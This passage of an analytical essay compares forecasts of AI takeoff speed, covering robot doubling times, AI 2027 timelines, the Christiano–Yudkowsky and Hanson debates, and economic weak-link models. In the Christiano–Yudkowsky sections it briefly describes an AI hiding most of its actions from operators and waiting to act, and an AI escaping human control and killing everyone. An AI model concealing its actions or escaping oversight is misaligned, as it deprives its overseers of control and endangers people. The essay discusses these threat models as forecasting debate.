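This is Solomonoff's pattern from the arithmetic of growth, with several doublings at each speed. Davidson and Hadshar think the Earth has enough room for this growth. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If each used 100 watts, like a human body, 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times as many.

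However, robots also need factories, mines and power stations, and the world already has many of those. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use can grow only 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or about 10 to 13 doublings. If learning depends on the growth of the whole industrial system, and the doubling time halves with every three doublings of that system, the doubling time would fall from a year to between two and five weeks. Their middle estimate, which counts only humanoid robots, is a doubling time of a few hours. They acknowledge that a slower experience curve for factories or other equipment could limit the pace of the whole expansion.

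The curves also come from industries where engineers had months or years to learn from each doubling. AI might learn faster, but it would still have to find out which motors wear out after a year of use.

### Whether the robots are nearly ready

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics and self-driving cars, debate when AI could run and expand its entire industrial base even if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

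Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots. Forethought's starting speed, without any learning, gives a similar estimate. Going from 10,000 robots to between 100 million and a billion takes 13 to 17 doublings, or 13 to 17 years at one doubling a year. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the same growth takes about six years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about learning and about when the first good prototype will arrive.

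Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their AI is poor. Lee puts more emphasis on their hardware. He notes that human hands have a fine sense of touch, and that a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying. He gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, which worked well when he saw them on a university campus six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. The example is good evidence that repairs and thin profits can delay the spread of a working machine, but weaker evidence about an economy in which AI designs the robots and can repair them.

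Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

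### Stage three: machines that copy themselves in days

Davidson and Hadshar expect the third stage to use atomically precise manufacturing. Smaller machines have more surface area relative to their volume, so they can take in material faster relative to their weight. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build an industrial economy, so Davidson and Hadshar use animals with brains as their comparison instead.

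Davidson and Hadshar conclude from animal reproduction rates that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. In warm conditions, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could become 202 adults in eight days, which is 6.7 doublings, or one every 1.2 days. Rats are stronger and more intelligent, and their population can double in about six weeks.

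The animals show that complex physical systems can copy themselves this quickly. But flies and rats eat food that other living things have made, and they produce only more flies and rats. A self-copying industry would have to start with rock and sunlight and make whatever its owners wanted. Davidson and Hadshar admit that no one can program a fruit fly like a computer. Animals also do not set an upper limit on speed, since evolution did not optimize them to be the fastest possible factories. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls the fruit-fly comparison weak evidence on its own and prefers engineering studies, such as Damon Binder's design for solar power that robots could double in weeks.

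The stages might not come in this order. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that AI could develop advanced nanotechnology before an industrial explosion begins, and Cotra thinks tiny, partly biological machines might arrive before capable humanoid robots. Either development would bring the staged view close to Yudkowsky's.

In their podcast, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that during a fast industrial explosion, a country with twice its rival's output might gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. They also consider whether an authoritarian state that lost the race to build advanced AI could still be the first to industrialise with it.

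### Cotra's year or two

In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra says a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after starting work. This rough estimate covers only the invention of these technologies.

In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of AI research into three milestones:

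| Milestone | Meaning | Cotra's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI can make at least some progress without people | Within a couple of years |
| Parity | Removing the AIs would slow research more than removing the people | Another couple of years |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would speed research up | Within another year |

The last step is short because an AI company at parity would have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. Cotra and Piper made a similar argument earlier in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, estimating that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times and reach vastly superhuman AI in under a year.

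Together, the guesses put supremacy in research around 2031 and near-light-speed designs a year or two later. Cotra expects the resulting AIs to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating mines, chip factories and power plants would then mostly require installing AI and building enough robots. In an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, from January 2026, she doubts that once the technology is capable enough, regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

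Cotra's claim about spacecraft is much bolder than Forethought's estimate of a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, two years would yield roughly twenty years of progress. For Cotra to be right, near-light-speed craft would have to be only about twenty years away at the human pace, or AI would have to speed up engineering far more than tenfold. Cotra's view fits the second possibility, but Epoch AI objects that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult such technologies would be to develop.

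### AI 2027 and its revised dates

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues describe a software explosion month by month at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the version where the company keeps racing ahead, the main dates are:

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coders, but is faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers | March 2027 |
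| AI does the same for all the thinking involved in AI research | August 2027 |
| AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 |
| AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

The mechanism in this scenario is recursive self-improvement. AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster in early 2026, three times as fast by January 2027 and about 50 times as fast in September. By then, 300,000 copies of the AI think at 50 times human speed, roughly equivalent to 15 million human researchers. Progress speeds up only fiftyfold because hardware limits even the software stage, as the copies have to share a limited supply of computing for their experiments.

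Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the year's progress could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. That range includes both a hard and a soft takeoff.

They have also changed their view of when it would start. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) then gave earlier forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of the coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every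 four months, faster than they had thought.

Kokotajlo also estimated that events were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's speed. The scenario was published in April 2025, and in it a superhuman coder arrives 23 months later. At 65 per cent of that speed, the coder would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them.

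These revisions mostly concern when AI will take over coding. They provide much less evidence about how quickly superintelligence would follow, and almost none about how fast robots could build factories.

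## The case for a soft takeoff

In the staged view, the takeoff still begins with a surge inside a few AI companies, and the rest of the economy catches up later. Paul Christiano and Robin Hanson expect equally dramatic growth eventually, but they think the wider world will take part from early on. Christiano argues that weaker AI will already have transformed the economy before anyone builds superintelligence. Hanson argues from economic history that great accelerations come from whole economies rather than single projects.

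### Christiano's definition

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output (the value of everything the world produces in a year) doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate, so even a slow takeoff would bring the fastest growth in history.

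In an invented example, human workers produce 100 units in year 0 and their output grows by 3 per cent a year. On the soft path, AI adds 1 unit in year 0, and its output triples every year. On the hard path, world output grows by the same 3 per cent a year for five years and then rises tenfold in a single year.

| Year | Human output | AI output (soft path) | World output (soft path) | Growth over the year | World output (hard path) |
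|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – | 101 |
| 1 | 103 | 3 | 106 | 5% | 104 |
| 2 | 106 | 9 | 115 | 9% | 107 |
| 3 | 109 | 27 | 136 | 18% | 110 |
| 4 | 113 | 81 | 194 | 42% | 114 |
| 5 | 116 | 243 | 359 | 85% | 117 |
| 6 | 119 | 729 | 848 | 136% | 1,170 |

On the soft path, output more than triples between years 1 and 5, before it first doubles within a single calendar year. On the hard path, it rises by only 13 per cent in those four years. Yet the two paths look much alike at first. By year 2, AI output has grown ninefold, but someone who watched only total output would see just a strong boom.

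A comment under the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses the same kind of sum to find the boundary between the two cases. Let human output stay at H while AI output, A, multiplies by r every year. The first one-year doubling starts when

H + rA = 2(H + A), which gives A = H / (r − 2).

If r is 3, AI output equals human output at that moment, so the world economy has already doubled from its level before AI. If r is 10, AI output is an eighth of human output, and the economy has grown by 12.5 per cent. The second path is smooth but still fails Christiano's test, so his definition depends on steepness as well as continuity. The calculation also assumes that AI can replace human work completely. If many tasks still need people, total output will grow more slowly.

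In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander uses Mount Everest to illustrate how a continuous takeoff can still be fast. No point on the mountain's face is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the face is still steep. His example is Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

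AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied a general form of the test to history. It looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such cases only between about 10,000 and 3000 BC, as farming spread. By this measure, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff.

### A slightly worse version, earlier

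Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of any powerful system is easier to build, so someone will build it first. If it is almost as useful, people will already be using it when the better version arrives. The prospect of profit makes this more likely. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world, and enjoyed six months of enormous profits.

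Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed what this means for self-improvement in an online conversation. Christiano estimated that once AI contributed about as much to progress as human researchers did, it would take about a year to become twice as useful, not a few weeks. Research would then move twice as fast, so the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. This is Solomonoff's shrinking series again, but it starts at a human pace. An AI that could explode in a day would come years after one that could explode in a month, and the earlier system would already have set off the explosion.

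The jump from apes to humans, Yudkowsky's main evidence, is the most obvious counterexample. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science or build power stations. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find the useful abilities early and improve them step by step.

He also said a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or were unable to, and then suddenly changed course. His view would also move towards Yudkowsky's if total investment rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. A soft takeoff therefore depends on people using each advance soon after it becomes possible.

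### Where Yudkowsky disagreed

Yudkowsky accepted that earlier, weaker systems would exist, but he denied that they would have nearly as much effect. For example, a year before Bitcoin appeared, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had a tenth as many transactions. A tiny change in design can push k, the multiplication factor in his uranium comparison, from just below 1 to just above it. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators might wait to act until it could hide everything.

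He thought the human example still held despite Christiano's reply. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a modest change to an ape's brain that opened up hundreds of new fields at once. Such a change must therefore be possible, and AI researchers might find it before weaker systems had spread through the economy. They might also find it in a neglected area of research. The Wright brothers succeeded when spending on transport was heavy, but very little of that money went into aeroplanes.

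Yudkowsky also expected few economic effects before takeoff because of regulation. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so better vaccine design would not shorten it much. He expected world output to grow at about 5 per cent a year until an AI escaped human control and killed everyone. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and chips left plenty of room for growth, and that some countries would probably allow it.

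Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether general intelligence has a threshold, and how much of the economy AI would change before crossing it. Christiano thought economic growth of 10 per cent in a single year was very likely before any catastrophe, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. But they struggled to find a bet that Yudkowsky could win before the catastrophe he expected. Christiano objected that someone who makes few predictions in advance should not claim each surprise as a success. The complaint about Yudkowsky's record is fair, but it does not show that there is no threshold.

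### Hanson's economic eras

Hanson argues that even a spectacular advance in one part of a complex system, such as a tractor with thousands of parts, usually makes the whole only slightly better. In *Economics of the Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he argues that most small improvements come from people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. The world economy has more interacting parts than any other human system, so it should improve the most smoothly.

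Only a few innovations, such as farming and industry, have changed the economy's growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models history as a series of eras, each with its own doubling time. A new way of producing things can grow quickly for a long time inside the old economy, but total growth speeds up only when it becomes large enough to dominate. Farming populations, for example, grew for several thousand years before farming overtook hunting.

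Hanson then asked how fast growth would be in a further era if the transition to it sped up growth by as much as one of the earlier transitions did. In his preferred model, which is the source of the doubling times that Bostrom reports, the next era's doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

That precision is misleading. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that described the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. It gave possible doubling times of 0.05 (about 18 days), 0.1, 1 and 4 years. We can't tell from the data which model to trust. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a commenter who had built his own growth model warned that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may add little to an ordinary argument.

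The 2008 article gives a doubling time of "a week to a month", but its starting figures, a current doubling time of about 15 years and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, give three weeks to three months. The printed range fits the 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's earlier model much better. Hanson also warned that we would be fools to expect every pattern to continue. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, a later blog post, he still thinks we would be crazy to ignore these patterns.

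Hanson's explanation for the next era relies on machines that could do most mental work as well as a person, not on superintelligence. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such machines would remove the economy's main shortage. Firms could copy trained workers instead of waiting for children to grow up and go to school. The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a growing economy would put more effort into improving computers. By contrast, Hanson expected even radical nanotechnology to do little more than make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was then less than 10 per cent of the American economy.

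The change would still be quick. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Within two more years, it might grow a millionfold. Hanson's takeoff is soft because it gives years of visible warning and involves the whole economy, even though it ends at a pace no human institution could match.

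### The debate of 2008

Yudkowsky wrote *Hard Takeoff* and *Sustained Strong Recursion* during a debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. He expected a few deep insights to produce a general AI, while Hanson expected many specialised tools and a slow accumulation of knowledge, with firms buying and selling improvements. Hanson thought it unlikely that a single machine would go through a series of breakthroughs in a week, unnoticed, and then take over the world. His best guess was that human-level machines would be whole brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular people's brains.

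By 2021, Yudkowsky believed that events had refuted Hanson. AlphaGo had broken the trend in computer Go, AlphaFold 2 had shocked protein researchers, and GPT-3 could do many tasks that nobody had built it for. He said he had been wrong too, because progress had been even more abrupt than he had expected. Christiano thought Yudkowsky exaggerated the jumps. He attributed AlphaGo's leap to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led, and thought such a leap would be much harder in an industry that had already invested trillions.

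Since then, each side has been partly right. General models now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to a collection of specialised tools, and they arrived before brain emulation. But they were built by large companies rather than by a small project with a few insights. The companies trained them on knowledge that millions of people had written down, using chips from a worldwide industry, and their rivals have stayed close. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public ones. The true gap may be wider, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

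### Christiano's predictions by December 2026

Coding assistants have developed much as Christiano predicted. In 2021, he said OpenAI's Codex was a better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful, and he expected "slightly less crappy" versions to follow. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Christiano also expected AI to double the speed of AI research before any explosion. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Sarma and colleagues consider such acceleration the most relevant early sign of rapid gains or a sudden jump. A doubling without an explosion supports Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement comes before powerful self-improvement. Yudkowsky could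 reply that the multiplication factor is still below one.

Investment has also moved in the direction Christiano predicted. In 2021 he estimated that about $10 billion a year was being spent on AI research, and he expected trillions to go into AI research, chips and computing clusters before the end. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. However, Christiano also expected competitors to erode the chipmaker Nvidia's lead and bring down its high prices. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. A leader can evidently keep its advantage for years even when rivals have a strong incentive to catch up.

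Yudkowsky made the better forecast about mathematics. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. He had said that such a result might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent.

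The bet is weak evidence about jumps, because both men thought the result unlikely and Christiano noted that few people had invested in the field. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond them. AI has since gone much further, and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This suggests that Christiano underestimated how quickly AI would improve in mathematics, but not necessarily that he was wrong to expect it to improve step by step.

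Christiano's central prediction is still unsettled. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that American output per hour had risen by only 2.1 per cent in a year. Both paths in the invented example start with growth like this. If superintelligence arrived within a year or two and quickly rebuilt the economy, a four-year doubling would not have time to happen, and the takeoff would be hard by Christiano's definition.

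### From a soft takeoff to the stars

A soft takeoff can still lead to rapid expansion through space. In 2021, Christiano gave a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun, as an example of the world after an intelligence explosion. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about the years before it. Hanson, who expects a gradual start on Earth, later modelled alien civilisations that spread at a large fraction of the speed of light.

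If a soft takeoff delayed the first probes by ten years, they would finish a 100,000-year crossing of the Galaxy only 0.01 per cent later. But for people on Earth, the delay could affect who sends the probes and what they are built to do. Governments would see annual growth of 18, 42 and then 85 per cent before the first calendar year in which output doubled, and they could bargain over launches while many of them still had factories and AI of their own. If AI output tripled every year, a country three months behind the leader would still have about three-quarters of the leader's AI output.

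## The case for gradual diffusion

Christiano and Hanson expect AI to transform the economy within a few years of learning to do most human work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades, even if AI keeps improving quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world only as fast as people found uses for them and reorganized their work around them. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread in the same way, not because they consider it unimportant.

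In September 2025, they published a guide to the argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They reason that AI helps or harms people when someone puts it to use, and that many of the obstacles that slow its use lie outside the technology. They doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove those obstacles by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

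On this view, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind, because the prediction is about how widely AI is used, not what it can do. This reasoning is consistent, but it means the prediction can be tested only with slow-moving economic data.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises. Narayanan, in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each:

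| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies build products with it | An AI code editor |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals write simple apps with AI |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and habits change | Software tailored to each person |

AI companies can now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, whereas households in the 1990s waited years for computers and internet connections to become affordable. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can have access to an ability without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 per cent of American adults used generative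 AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Even if AI doubled what people got done in those hours, total output would rise by only about 0.5 to 3.5 per cent.

These figures are from before AI agents could finish a day's work on their own, so use has probably grown a good deal since.

Liability and regulation slow adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. A doctor who relies on a wrong answer may face a malpractice claim, and AI that counts as a medical device needs a regulator's approval. As long as the doctor is responsible, someone has to check the AI's work, which takes human time however good the AI becomes.

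Institutions can also keep using old technology long after something better exists. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising. The same could happen in research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes research that AI could do from research it actually does, since slow diffusion or regulation might keep people in research jobs.

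*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. The leading AI companies are a counterexample to slow adoption, since AI already writes most of their code, and their adoption matters most for self-improvement. Hospitals and airports could take decades to adopt AI without slowing a software-driven intelligence explosion.

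### Electric motors in factories

The usual historical example is electrification, which the economist Paul David studied. Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises his study. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light.

Factories took even longer to benefit from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. At first, owners replaced the engine with electric motors that each drove a group of machines through a shaft, so the machines still had to stand along the shafts. Later they put a separate motor in each machine, which let them arrange machines in the order the work required and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. This layout became dominant in the 1920s, and manufacturing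 productivity growth rose by about five percentage points in the decade after 1919, some forty years after the first power stations.

Much of the delay in electrifying factories made economic sense. The old factories still worked, and few owners would tear down a usable building to save on drive belts. AI will meet the same reluctance wherever firms have expensive equipment that still earns money. Unlike an electric motor, however, a sufficiently capable AI could work out how to rearrange the factory, and it could also run new firms that had nothing old to replace.

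Whether a technology keeps raising productivity growth after it has spread depends on its type. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) note that the light bulb raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. They contrast it with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research. If AI resembled only the light bulb, it would leave people richer, but the economy would return to its old growth rate once AI had spread.

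### Weak links

A firm that adopts AI immediately may still gain little if the rest of its work stays slow. Economists call the slow parts weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings stiffened in the cold. Perfecting every other part would not have saved it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links will delay most of the economic gains from AI.

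Suppose an insurance claim takes eight hours, four to read documents and four to inspect damage. If AI does the reading instantly, each claim takes four hours, so the same staff can handle twice as many. In general, if s is the share of working time that AI reduces to nothing, then

output multiplies by 1 / (1 − s).

At a share of 75 per cent, output quadruples. At 95 per cent it rises 20-fold, and at 99 per cent 100-fold.

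The insurance staff spend the time they save on more inspections. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) considers an economy in which people don't move to the remaining tasks. The result then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one task can replace another. If one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, the ratio of its use to the other's rises by about σ per cent. At σ = 0 the economy needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

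Let s now be the share of the economy's spending that goes to the automated tasks. Let A be the amount of those tasks and B the amount of all others, both measured relative to today. Output Y, also relative to today, follows from

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = s × A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × B^((σ−1)/σ).

If σ is below 1, the exponents are negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as A becomes infinite. With B still at 1, this leaves

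Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Unlimited supplies of the automated tasks therefore give a finite gain:

| Share of spending automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.005 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
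| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 in their main calculations and assume that cognitive work earns a third of national income. They print the gain from automating all cognitive work as 18 per cent, though their formula gives 19. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a 19 per cent gain from automating half of all inputs, citing Jones's published article. That figure matches σ = 0.2.

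The choice of σ matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between labour and capital as a whole, a related but different quantity. If σ is 0.5, automating all cognitive work would raise output by 50 per cent.

There is some historical support for gradual diffusion. Jones notes that someone with a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one could use in the 1970s, but isn't 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. This steady trend shows that great inventions can leave the growth rate unchanged. However, none of those technologies could do most human thinking, so the trend doesn't show that AI will leave it unchanged too.

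### A slow explosion

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He assumed that AI would remain roughly as capable as it was in 2023. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points. AI can now do far more than it could in 2023, so Acemoglu's estimate is mainly of historical interest.

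Jones and Tonetti instead assume that machines improve and take over more tasks each year, including research tasks. They found that in American private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the ones they already did, 87 per cent of later productivity growth would have disappeared.

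The researchers asked ChatGPT when machines had taken over each task, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half that in ChatGPT's answers, the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then ran the model forward. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives newer results for two cases:

- If AI continues the past pattern of automation, annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only about 3 per cent over several decades. Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) puts the gain in output by 2040 at 4 per cent.
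- If every kind of machine improves as quickly as computers have, annual growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

In the March draft, growth in the fast case was just under 10 per cent in 2040, so the forecast is sensitive to small changes in the model. At 13 per cent a year, income doubles in less than six years. In the draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones concludes that growth could explode, but slowly.

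The weak-link formula also allows output to rise quickly at the end, though. In the insurance example, making the first half of the work instant only doubles output, while raising the instant share from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies it by five. An AI that learned the last few tasks quickly would cause a sudden jump after years of small gains. Jones and Tonetti get a gradual rise because machines in their model take over those tasks gradually, at a pace based on history.

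### The record in 2026

AI's abilities and the economy have changed at very different speeds. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, ones people had been paid to do, at least as well as a professional. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent.

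The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. Axios attributed the upward revision partly to business investment in AI. A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, before it does any useful work. Output per hour is a better sign of what AI contributes, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an annual rise of 2.1 per cent, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November.

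So far this is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In May 2026, they noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of the labour market because growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent.

But there is a simpler reason why a 16-fold rise in the score might barely show in productivity. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that checking an AI's work takes a quarter as long as doing the job, and that a person has to redo every failure:

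| AI success rate | Human time per job (doing it without AI = 1) | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.25 + 0.975 = 1.225 | None; AI wastes time |
| 41.3% | 0.25 + 0.587 = 0.837 | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 | 2.9 times |

An AI can improve enormously and still be worth little if it fails most of the time, but its value rises steeply once it fails less often. The figures for 2026 fit slow diffusion, but they also fit an economy just before that steep rise.

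The statistics may also miss some gains. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* cites research suggesting that national accounts can understate AI's contribution when it improves quality or saves time without changing what customers pay. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* adds that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the data. Several years with a success rate above 90 per cent would provide a much better test. If productivity still grew by only 2 per cent a year over that period, the case for gradual diffusion would be strong.

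### Moving people to the remaining tasks

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks weak links will do little to hold back an automated economy. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 tasks could move to that one. He expects AI to learn the last task before then.

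Jones and Tonetti's model supports this arithmetic. A formula in their appendix covers workers who move freely between tasks and are equally good at all of them. If machines with unlimited productivity take over a share s of these workers' tasks, output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)). Automating half the tasks then at least doubles output, even at σ = 0. At σ = 0.3, output is multiplied by 2.7, compared with 1.35 in the table above. Automating 19 tasks in 20 raises output at least 20-fold.

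However, workers also need equipment. Suppose office workers, manual workers and the owners of capital each receive a third of national income. AI takes over the office work, and all the displaced workers move into manual jobs, which they do as well as the people already there. Manual labour doubles, but the amount of machinery stays the same. With σ at 0.3, output rises by 48 per cent, compared with 19 per cent under Jones and Tonetti's formula if nobody moves, but industry has to build more machines before the full gain arrives. Many accountants would also need years of training to become electricians.

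Binder's stronger point is that expanding physical production doesn't require every kind of work. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may still do for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Factories that build more factories need electricians but not kindergarten teachers. Binder measures physical output and leaves out the services people may prefer to get from other people. The economy he describes could therefore produce vastly more steel and machinery while Jones's measure of income, which includes those services, rose much more slowly. Binder's measure is the relevant one for whether AI could spread through the physical world.

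The timing of robots is therefore a central disagreement. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. It forecasts that robots will match human workers around 2030 and that annual growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fast case. If Lee is right that cheap, durable robots are decades away, Jones's slower forecasts look much more likely.

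### Delay

Binder accepts that firms will take time to adopt AI but thinks this would only postpone an industrial explosion. He says a few more years make little difference when nobody knows whether AI will match human workers in 2030 or 2050. He also compares AI to skilled workers entering an economy, who need less preparation than a new kind of machine because they can learn how a firm already operates.

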